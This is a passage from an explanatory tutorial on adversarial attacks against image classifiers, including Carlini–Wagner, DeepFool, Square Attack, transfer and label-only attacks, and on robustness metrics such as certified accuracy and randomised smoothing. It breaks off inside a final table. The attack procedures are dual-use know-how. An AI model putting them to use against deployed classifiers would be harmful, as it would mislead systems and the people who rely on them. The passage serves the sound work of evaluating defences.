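He also found that the networks differ clearly in how many steps it takes to change a picture's label, which is doubtful for the same reason. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy suggests that, of the pictures classified correctly before the attack, about 85% for one network and 89% for the other are still classified correctly after it at 0.1, a modest difference.

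One of his findings does hold at a single budget, 0.1. The two networks were almost equally robust there, but successive gradients pointed in similar directions for one (an average cosine similarity of 0.76 at the first step, where 1 means the same direction) and in much less similar directions for the other (0.20). Steady gradients are therefore a poor guide to robustness, at least for this one small network design. Robustness at one budget also may not carry over to a larger one. The network that kept 72.98% accuracy at the budget it had trained for kept only 8.35% at twice that budget.

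### The choice of loss

PGD can also fail with good step settings if the loss has no usable gradient. Cross-entropy depends on the softmax probabilities, which depend on the scale of the logits. The three-class network from earlier gave a cat picture the logits 2, 1 and 0. If the developer multiplies all logits by 1,000, every picture keeps its label and every adversarial example still works. But the probability of "dog" falls to about 10^−434, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cat's probability becomes exactly 1, the gradient of the loss becomes zero, and PGD stays where it started.

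Gradient masking occurs when a defence's gradients are absent, noisy or misleading, so that gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) demonstrates this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. A 100-step PGD attack was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Simply dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the predicted labels, gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

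The best-known case is defensive distillation. The developer trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce its probabilities, dividing the logits by a "temperature" such as 100 during training. The developer stops dividing after training, so the logits are far larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner found that their absolute values summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without distillation. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

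Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem with a logit margin loss. In its untargeted form it is

(largest logit among the wrong classes) − (logit of the correct class)

which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. For the cat picture it is 1 − 2 = −1. Its slopes don't vanish when the network is confident, because it skips the softmax. It also measures the attacker's goal more directly. A probability of 0.4 for "cat" gives a cross-entropy of 0.92 whether dog and ship have 0.3 each, in which case the label is correct, or dog has 0.5, in which case it is wrong. The margin differs between the two.

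With this loss, Carlini and Wagner's attacks found adversarial examples for every test picture on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The attacks needed somewhat larger changes on distilled networks than on undistilled ones. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change for a random target class rose from 0.33 to 0.60, which is still small. FGSM continued to fail on distilled networks even after they divided the logits by the temperature, and they could not explain why.

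The choice of loss matters much less for a network with useful gradients. Using PGD on their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured 46.8% accuracy with the margin loss after 30 steps and 45.8% with cross-entropy after 20. The margin loss can also fail, because a sufficiently extreme rescaling of the logits can hide its gradient too. AutoAttack, a later standard test, therefore includes a loss that corrects for scale.

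### DeepFool

Attacks on the smallest-change problem have no budget to project onto, so they need another way to decide how far to go. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the fact that the distance to the boundary of a linear classifier has an exact formula. For two classes and the L2 norm, the smallest change is

δ = −(score / ‖w‖₂²) × w

For the three-value classifier, that is −(0.3/5.25) × (2, −1, 0.5), the change of length 0.131 found earlier. This change puts the input exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the final change by 1.02 to cross it, which makes the score −0.006.

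DeepFool uses the gradient to build a linear approximation of the network at the current picture, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the network assigns a different label. Suppose a classifier has a single input value x and a curved score, x² − 0.25, and the input is 1. The score is 0.75 and the slope is 2, so the first move is −0.75/2, to 0.625, where the score is still positive. The next two moves lead to 0.5125 and then to 0.5002, very near the true boundary at 0.5. This is Newton's method for solving equations, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors describe DeepFool as related to it.

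With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class by dividing the gap between the logits by the length of the gap's gradient, then moves towards the nearest class. This may not be the class with the second-highest logit. For example, if "cat" leads "dog" by 1 and "ship" by 2, and the gradient lengths are 2 and 8, the estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.25, so DeepFool moves towards "ship". An L∞ version divides by the sum of the slopes' absolute values instead. On the three-value picture, it again gives 0.3/3.5.

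On one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool changed pictures by an average of 2.3% of their L2 length, compared with 12% for FGSM and 2.4% for the slower search that Szegedy and his co-authors had used. DeepFool took about a second per picture, and the slower search took more than 50 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair to FGSM, because FGSM is designed for L∞ and the researchers measured the change in L2. But a gap this large also reflects FGSM's single step.

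DeepFool always moves to whichever boundary looks nearest, and its designers acknowledge that it may miss the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner later found that DeepFool needed an average L2 change of 0.85 on their CIFAR-10 network, while their own attack, aimed at the easiest wrong class, needed 0.17.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack combines the size of the change and the success of the attack in one quantity to minimise:

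‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

For a target class t, f is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, or zero once t has the largest logit. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to success relative to keeping the perturbation small.

For the three-value picture with "dog" as the target, we can take f to be the score when it is positive and zero otherwise. If c = 0.05, the best change is (−0.05, +0.025, −0.0125), which lowers the score only to 0.169. A larger change would increase the distance term by more than it reduced the term c·f. The attack first reaches the boundary at c = 0.114, with the same change of length 0.131 as before. Larger values of c give the same change, because f is already zero at the boundary and can't fall further.

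With a network, a large c leads to a larger change than necessary, because the optimiser's first steps move sharply towards the target class and do little to keep the change small. The attacker therefore searches for the smallest c that succeeds, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, or up to 200,000 gradient computations for one picture. A typical PGD test uses a few dozen or a few hundred.

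That comparison covered seven choices of f on MNIST. With random target classes, the logit margin and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, but the average L2 change was 3.47 for the logit margin and 4.35 for cross-entropy. Three functions built on the softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of the pictures. Carlini and Wagner argue that this happens because the slopes of probability-based losses are tiny near the original picture and hundreds of thousands of times larger near the adversarial one, so a value of c large enough to start the search is far too large to finish it well.

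The attack keeps pixel values valid without clipping them, because clipping can disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. The attacker writes each value of the new picture as ½(tanh(u) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any number u, and optimises u. The attacker can also require the target class to lead by a chosen margin κ. This produces a larger change and a more confident error, and the resulting examples are more likely to fool other networks.

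Image files store brightness in whole levels, and rounding to those levels can undo an attack this precise. If the average CIFAR-10 change of 0.17 were spread evenly over all 3,072 values, each value would change by about 0.8 of a level. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results and, where rounding made the attack fail, adjusted one value at a time until it worked again.

The extra computation helps less under L∞. For random target classes on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack needed an average change of 0.013, compared with 0.014 for repeated sign steps. For the easiest target class, the sign steps needed a slightly smaller change, about 0.008 compared with 0.009.

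### Changing only a few pixels

Under an L0 limit, the gradient helps the attacker choose which pixels to change. In the three-value picture, lowering only the first value from 0.5 to just under 0.35 makes the score negative. Changing only the second would require raising it by more than 0.3. Changing only the third can't make the score negative, because even lowering it to 0 takes just 0.1 off the score.

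The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), uses a network's Jacobian to choose which pixels to change. The Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how each class's output responds to each pixel. When brightening pixels, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the attacker discards any pixel that would lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. The attacker then changes the remaining pixel with the strongest combined effect, recomputes the table and repeats. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues made the network classify digits as any chosen class with 97.10% success, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

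In practice, JSMA scores pixels in pairs, which becomes impractical for large pictures. Carlini and Wagner calculate that an ImageNet picture would require about 2^36 (70 billion) operations per step. Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. For random target classes on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56. A different, smaller set of pixels might still work, because the attack never reconsiders a pixel it has frozen.

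## How do attacks work without gradients?

An attacker who can't read a classifier's weights can't compute its input gradient, but can still learn a lot from the classifier's answers. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes two limits on such an attacker: how many images the attacker may submit, called the query budget, and how much detail each answer contains. The attacker needs a different method depending on whether they see scores, only labels or no answers at all.

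### Estimating the gradient from scores

The most direct method measures each slope by trial. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h and submits the picture, then lowers the same value by h and submits it again. The slope for value i is approximately

[L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is a change of 1 in value i and 0 in all the others. This estimate is called a central difference. Take the three-value picture from the previous section, (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), with its score of 0.3. Moving the first value by 0.01 in each direction gives scores of 0.32 and 0.28, so the slope is 0.04/0.02 = 2, which is the classifier's weight for that value.

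Each slope takes two queries to estimate, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 536,406 on a 299 × 299 image, the input size of Inception-v3, a common ImageNet network. A 20-step PGD attack would need twenty such gradients.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made this practical by estimating the slopes for 128 randomly chosen values at a time and updating only those values. For ImageNet, they also searched for a 32 × 32 perturbation and enlarged it to fit the picture. Their attack follows Carlini and Wagner's, which needs the gap between two logits. The classifier returns only probabilities, but the attacker can recover the gap because it equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

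The attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture in the untargeted test, with an average L2 change of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the white-box original. On ImageNet it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 pictures, using up to 384,000 queries for each. A targeted attack that turned a bagel into a grand piano took about 3.9 million queries before it first succeeded. The change h made to pixel values in the queries was 0.0001, about a fortieth of a brightness step, so a service that accepts only 8-bit images would round it away.

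Attackers can use fewer queries by changing every value at once in a random direction. In the three-value example, the direction (+1, +1, −1) has a slope of 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and (+1, −1, +1) has a slope of 3.5. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging the results gives (2, −1.5, 1.5). This is a rough estimate of the true gradient, (2, −1, 0.5), but all three signs are right, and PGD's signed step uses only the signs. The estimate took four queries instead of six. Another pair of directions might get a sign wrong, but averaging over more directions reduces the error.

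*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses random directions whose entries are +1 or −1, a method known as SPSA. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) draws its directions from a normal distribution and passes the estimated gradient to PGD. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, this attack made Inception-v3 give a randomly chosen wrong label for 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The median attack took 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to compute one full central-difference gradient on that network. When the classifier returned only its top label and that label's score, the success rate was 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries.

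### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do without a gradient estimate altogether. Their attack is a random search: it proposes a change at random and keeps it if the result is better for the attacker. Each proposal costs one query. The quantity to lower is the margin by which the correct class's score leads the best wrong one. Under an L∞ limit the attack works as follows:

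1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour by either +ε or −ε, chosen at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. At first it covers 5% of the picture, or 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 image.
3. For each colour, set all the values in the square to their originals plus ε or their originals minus ε, again at random, and clip them to the range from 0 to 1.
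4. Submit the picture. Keep the new square if the margin is the lowest so far, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat with new squares, halving their area at fixed points. In a run of 10,000 queries, the halvings come after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, by which time the side has shrunk from 50 pixels to 3.
6. Stop when the classifier makes an error or the query budget runs out.

On the three-value picture with ε = 0.1, a "square" is a single value, and a run might look like this:

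| Query | Proposed change | Score for "cat" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+0.1, +0.1, +0.1) | 0.45 | starting point |
| 2 | (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1) | 0.05 | keep |
| 3 | (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 0.25 | undo |
| 4 | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | −0.05 | keep; the label is now "dog" |

The search ends at the same point as FGSM and PGD did.

Square Attack changes square blocks of pixels and tries only extreme values, because successful L∞ perturbations usually move almost every value by the full ε. Squares suit convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small square filters. A 6 × 6 block of changed pixels completely fills 16 different 3 × 3 windows, while a 3 × 12 strip fills ten and 36 widely scattered pixels fill none. On an ordinary ImageNet network, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average with squares, and 401 when they changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent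 signs.

With 10,000 queries and a budget of 0.05, the attack failed on at most 0.3% of pictures for each of three ordinary ImageNet networks. It used an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the network. For one network the median was 1, so the opening stripes were usually enough. These attacks were untargeted, which explains much of why they needed fewer queries than the 11,550 of Ilyas and colleagues. The budget was also more than three times the 4/255 that is now standard for ImageNet.

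### Changing a single pixel

Random search also works under an L0 limit, even when the attacker can change only one pixel. A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels, each with 256³ possible colours, which gives about 17 billion candidate changes. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched these with differential evolution, an algorithm that improves a population of candidates by combining them.

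The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a starting population of 400 candidates. Each candidate has five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The algorithm creates a new candidate by adding a fraction of the difference between two candidates to a third. If the third has a red value of 200, the other two have red values of 120 and 80, and the fraction is a half, the new red value is 200 + 0.5 × (120 − 80) = 220. In an untargeted attack, the new candidate replaces an old one if it lowers the probability of the correct class further. The attacker needs the classifier's scores to make this comparison, but no gradients. As the candidates gather around good solutions, the differences between them shrink and the search takes smaller steps.

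Su and colleagues could produce at least one wrong label by changing a single pixel in 68.36% of the pictures in a CIFAR-10 test set from the competition site Kaggle, and in 16.04% of ImageNet test pictures. The CIFAR-10 figure is a poor guide to that dataset in general. On the original test set, the attack succeeded on 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of pictures for three networks, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023). *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) adds that a network vulnerable to ordinary attacks may resist one-pixel changes, and vice versa.

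### Working from labels alone

Label-only attacks start with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, such as the original with heavy noise added, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. They start there because small changes to a correctly classified picture rarely change its label.

The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), works by trial and error. It starts with a picture the classifier already mislabels, moves it a small random step sideways and a small step towards the original, then submits the result. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the move. Otherwise it tries another. The picture gradually moves along the decision boundary, and the attack adjusts its step size as it goes. The final perturbations are about as small as those from gradient attacks, but Wiyatno and colleagues note that finding good ones can take hundreds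 of thousands of updates.

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses queries more efficiently. It first finds the boundary by binary search on the line from the starting picture to the original, repeatedly halving the segment that contains the boundary. Suppose the attacker of the three-value picture starts from (0, 0.8, 0.2), which the classifier labels "dog". The label is still "dog" halfway and three quarters of the way to the original, but it is "cat" at seven eighths. With two more queries, the attacker finds a "dog" picture just beyond the boundary, at an L2 distance of 0.140 from the original.

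At the boundary, some small random changes flip the label and others don't. HopSkipJump tries many such changes, adds up those that keep the label wrong and subtracts those that make it right. The sum points roughly along the gradient of the score, into the region of wrong labels. The attack takes a step in that direction, then searches for the boundary along the line back to the original image. In the example, a step of (−0.1, +0.05, −0.025) followed by an exact search reduces the distance from 0.140 to 0.133, and the smallest possible distance is 0.131.

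Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported that HopSkipJump needed significantly fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks, and *Back in Black* (2021) also describes it as outperforming the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries. Label-only attacks can still need millions of queries. Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute for the missing score by adding noise to a picture many times and counting how often the classifier still returned the target label. Their attack succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures, with a median of 2.7 million queries. At the price they quote for one commercial service, $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, that would cost about $6,500 per picture, compared with $22 for their attack with full scores.

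### Attacking a substitute

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a gradient attack on a substitute model and uses the resulting images against the real target. This can work because networks trained for the same task often share weaknesses, but it is much better at causing any error (an untargeted attack) than a chosen one (a targeted attack). *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that one well-known transfer attack has a success rate of up to 87.9% when untargeted and at most about 20% when targeted.

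Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. The table gives their success rates, in per cent, for five attacks crafted on a ResNet-50 substitute with a perturbation limit of 16/255. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, while ViT is a transformer, which has a quite different design.

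| Attack on the substitute | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Ten sign steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 |
| OPS, the best input-variation attack | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 |

Repeating the gradient step makes the attack almost perfect on the substitute but worse on the other two networks. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting, because the extra steps exploit peculiarities of the substitute that the other networks don't share.

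Momentum reduces the problem. At each step the attack adds the new gradient, scaled to a standard size, to a running total, and moves according to the signs of the total. Slopes that keep changing sign mostly cancel out, so the total mainly reflects those that persist. Input variation computes the gradient on resized, shifted or otherwise altered copies of the picture, which favours changes that don't depend on exact pixel positions. OPS combines such operations with random perturbations.

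An attacker can also use an ensemble, looking for one perturbation that fools several substitute models. Such a perturbation is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one model. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) finds that success rises steadily with the number of substitutes, but that with only a few, it varies widely depending on which models the attacker picks. An attacker who can query the target model can use the results to decide how much weight to give each substitute. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* reports successful targeted attacks with 20 substitutes and an average of only three queries.

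These figures may overstate how well the attacks work. The 16/255 budget is four times the ImageNet standard, and a substitute trained on the same pictures and classes as the target gives the attacker a lot of information. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that popular evaluations of transfer attacks rely on an assumption that breaks the black-box premise. Wang and colleagues also count as a success every attacked picture that the target mislabels, including any it would have mislabelled without the attack. On an adversarially trained network, the ten plain sign steps scored 39.7% and momentum raised this only to 40.6%, so much of that 40% may be ordinary error.

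### Query and transfer attacks on strong defences

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested black-box attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard, at the standard 4/255. They count an attack as successful if it changes the label that the model gave the clean picture. Their success rates, in per cent, for an older and a much stronger model were:

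| What the attacker uses | Attack | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | AutoAttack | 43.84 | 25.98 |
| Scores | Square Attack | 16.05 | 8.65 |
| Labels | SignFlip | 4.29 | 1.65 |
| Queries and ordinary substitutes | TREMBA | 3.56 | 1.25 |
| An ordinary substitute, no queries | Momentum attack | 1.68 | 0.56 |

TREMBA succeeded on 89.56% of pictures when the target was a ResNet-50 without adversarial training. Attacks that work this well on ordinary networks can still be nearly useless on robust ones.

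Part of the reason is the choice of substitute. Djilani and colleagues repeated the transfer attacks with adversarially trained substitutes. Against Swin-L, GHOST's success rate rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. The rate for BASES, which weights its substitutes using queries, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, which is better than Square Attack. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the change cut GHOST's success rate from 49.36% to 17.95%. Djilani and colleagues report that Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) saw a similar trend in *BlackboxBench*, a comparison of 59 black-box attacks, where transfer worked best when the substitute and the target had the same kind of training. A developer who reports that a defence survived transfer attacks should therefore say which substitutes the attacks used.

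### When gradients are available but unreliable

AutoAttack did far better than any of these methods in the table above, but they are still worth running when an evaluator has full access to the model, because they can expose gradient masking.

Andriushchenko and colleagues show this on Mądry's MNIST network, which was adversarially trained against L∞ changes. They attacked it under an L2 limit of 2.5, where its gradients are known to mislead PGD. PGD with 100 random restarts left an apparent accuracy of 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries left 2.4%. They found a similar gap on MNIST with logit squeezing, a defence that keeps a network's logits small. One PGD run left 70.6% accuracy and 10,000 restarts left 5.0%, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.6%.

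Attacks that estimate gradients can also reveal when a defence seems robust only because its gradients are obscured. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tested several training methods that give more weight to certain images. These methods tended not to improve robustness against SPSA, which estimates gradients, and the paper concludes that their apparent robustness came from obscured gradients. But estimated gradients are of little use where the scores are truly flat, such as when a developer multiplies all logits by 1,000 and the probabilities round to 1 and 0.

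Square Attack also fails if it sees only those rounded probabilities. It works as before if it sees the logits, because it depends only on whether the margin fell, not on how far. Label-only attacks never use the scores, so rescaling can't affect them. Wiyatno and colleagues note that the Boundary Attack gets past defensive distillation.

A black-box attack can fail because of its own limitations, even when the model is vulnerable. On the MNIST network where Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2.4%, another score-based attack, SignHunter, left it at 94.9% because its L2 version tries only changes that move every pixel value by the same amount. Square Attack is also much weaker than gradient attacks on many models with useful gradients, such as Swin-L. AutoAttack therefore runs it alongside three gradient attacks.

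## What do the standard robustness metrics measure?

The 2.4% accuracy that Square Attack left on the MNIST network and the 94.9% that SignHunter left are both estimates of one fixed quantity, the network's true robust accuracy. This is the share of test images for which every permitted change leaves the prediction correct:

robust accuracy at ε = share of test images (x, y) for which the classifier labels x + δ as y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

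The attacker may also leave an image unchanged, so any image the classifier gets wrong before an attack counts as an error in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at a budget of zero, and it can only fall or stay the same as the budget grows.

Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Researchers therefore estimate it, using attacks to find an upper bound and proofs to find a lower bound.

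### Proofs below, attacks above

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an image and a budget, and tries to prove that no change within that budget alters the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two types. A complete verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, but is too slow for large networks. An incomplete verifier is faster but sometimes returns "unknown".

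Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change to the image would alter the label. Both conditions are necessary because the proof shows only that the label is stable, and a verifier may prove this even when the classifier has labelled a cat as a dog.

An image with the answer "unknown" counts as a failure in certified accuracy, even if it is in fact safe. An image on which an attack fails counts as a success in accuracy under attack, even if a better attack would succeed. This gives the ordering

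certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any actual attack

Interval bound propagation, a simple incomplete method, can fail to prove that a safe image is safe. It works out the range that each number in the network can take, one layer at a time. Suppose a classifier has a single input, x = 0.5, with a budget of 0.1. Its first layer computes u = x and v = 0.8x, and its score is u − v. The score equals 0.2x, which stays positive, between 0.08 and 0.12, for every permitted x, so the label never changes. But the method treats the ranges of u and v separately. It subtracts the highest v, 0.48, from the lowest u, 0.4, and gets a lower bound of −0.08 for the score. Errors like this build up over many layers.

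Developers can use certified training to make such proofs succeed more often. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains how this differs from adversarial training. Adversarial training lowers the loss that an attack finds, which may be less than the worst-case loss. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and often reduces clean accuracy.

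RobustBench lists one verifiably trained CIFAR-10 model for which the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy almost meet. At the standard L∞ budget of 8/255, its developers proved an accuracy of at least 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%. The true figure must lie between these two, which differ by 0.4 points, or about 40 images in 10,000. However, the model's accuracy on unperturbed images is only 44.73%.

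The top model on the same leaderboard has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and no listed proof. It is very probably more robust than the verifiably trained model, but the scores don't prove it, because a better attack could in principle reduce its accuracy below the other model's proven 32.24%. Another entry, with 92.80% clean accuracy and 29.35% under attack, is less robust at this budget than the verifiably trained model, and no future attack can change that. Such scores prove that one model is more robust than another only when its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound.

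The verifiably trained model dates from 2020, and its 32.24% is no longer the best that certified methods can do. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders at this budget on CIFAR-10. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Under the L2 norm, the label then can't change within a distance of

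(highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2 × L)

For the cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, L = 1 gives a distance of 0.71. Computing this distance takes one ordinary run of the network, but L has to be known and small. Brau and colleagues explain that multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L that is usually far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, which shrinks the distance to 0.0007. Developers of Lipschitz-based networks therefore build layers whose constants are at most 1, then train the network to produce large gaps between its logits.

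### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses a base classifier to label noisy copies of an image, then returns the most common label. It works with any base classifier, including networks too large for most verifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how much an image can be altered before that label can change.

Suppose the base classifier answers "cat" with probability p when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each pixel value. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all the base classifiers that answer "cat" with probability p, the one most easily fooled by this shift is linear, with a boundary at right angles to it. For that classifier, the probability of "cat" after the shift is

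Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The result stays above one half, so "cat" keeps its majority, as long as the L2 length of δ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
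2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label. Fresh copies keep the choice of candidate from biasing the count.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) names the usual formula, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise abstain.

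If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "cat", the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.316, almost the full 0.32. With 90 out of 100 copies, the bound would be about 0.775 and the radius 0.19. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, or 0.95 at this noise level.

The procedure therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius for a given image, so Cohen and colleagues call the resulting score "approximate" certified accuracy. They certified 500 ImageNet images, which means at most 0.5 wrong certificates on average in the whole test. The ordering above still holds for practical purposes, but with a small statistical error.

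Their ImageNet results were:

| L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise permits larger radii but obscures the image, which lowers clean accuracy. The first row can't be used as a result for ImageNet's L∞ budget of 4/255, which permits perturbations with L2 lengths of up to about 6.1. Later methods have raised these scores. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, 2.1 points above the best earlier method it tested.

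### Attack success rate

Many papers report how often the attack succeeds instead of how often the classifier survives. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before an attack, and 450 of those 900 after it. The same experiment gives three percentages:

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| Success rate over correctly classified images | 450 / 900 | 50% |
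| Success rate with original errors counted | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |

An attack's success rate can be measured over only the images the model classified correctly before the attack, or over all images. Converting the first kind to robust accuracy requires the clean accuracy. If clean accuracy is 90% and the success rate is 50%, robust accuracy is 90% × (1 − 50%) = 45%. The second kind is 100% minus robust accuracy, or 55% in this example. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares attacks with each other, uses the second definition. A reader who mistook the 55% for the first kind would calculate a robust accuracy of 40.5%, which is 4.5 percentage points too low.

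A success rate over correctly classified images describes the attack well, because it leaves out images the classifier already got wrong. It is less suitable for comparing defences. If a second classifier labels 600 images correctly before the attack and 400 after it, the attack success rate is 33%, compared with 50% for the first classifier, even though the second classifier gets fewer attacked images right.

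### Combining attacks image by image

An attacker needs only one attack to work on a given image, and it can be a different attack for each image. The table shows the results of three attacks on ten images that the classifier labels correctly before any attack. A cross means that the classifier mislabelled the attacked image.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
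| A | × | × | × | × | | | | | | | 60% |
| B | | | × | × | × | × | | | | | 60% |
| C | × | × | | | × | × | | | | | 60% |
| Any of the three | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | 40% |

Each attack leaves 60% of the ten images correctly classified, but only four images survive all three attacks, so accuracy against the three together is 40%. Averaging the three scores would give 60%, and so would taking the lowest. The correct figure can't be calculated from the separate scores because it depends on which images each attack breaks. If all three had broken the same four images, 60% would have survived, and if they had overlapped as little as possible, none would have. An evaluator therefore has to record each attack's result on every image.

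Critics faulted DeepSec, an earlier benchmark cited by Croce and colleagues, for averaging over attacks. To save computation, an evaluator can run each attack only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. If attack A breaks four of ten images and attack B breaks two more, B runs on six images and attack C on four. The three attacks then take 20 runs instead of 30, with the same final score.

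Adding attacks to an evaluation can only lower a defence's measured accuracy or leave it unchanged. On RobustBench, AutoAttack left one CIFAR-10 defence with 18.50% accuracy. One more run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered that to 7.40%.

### Minimum distances and accuracy curves

Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't distinguish an image that fails at 9/255 from one that survives up to 30/255. An attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's output, such as DeepFool, gives more detail because it returns a distance for each image. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images whose distance is larger than that budget. Plotting it against the budget gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls.

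The curves of two models can cross. Suppose two models classify five images, with these smallest harmful changes in brightness steps (an image misclassified from the start has a distance of zero):

| | Distances | Correct at 8 steps | Correct at 12 steps | Median distance | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
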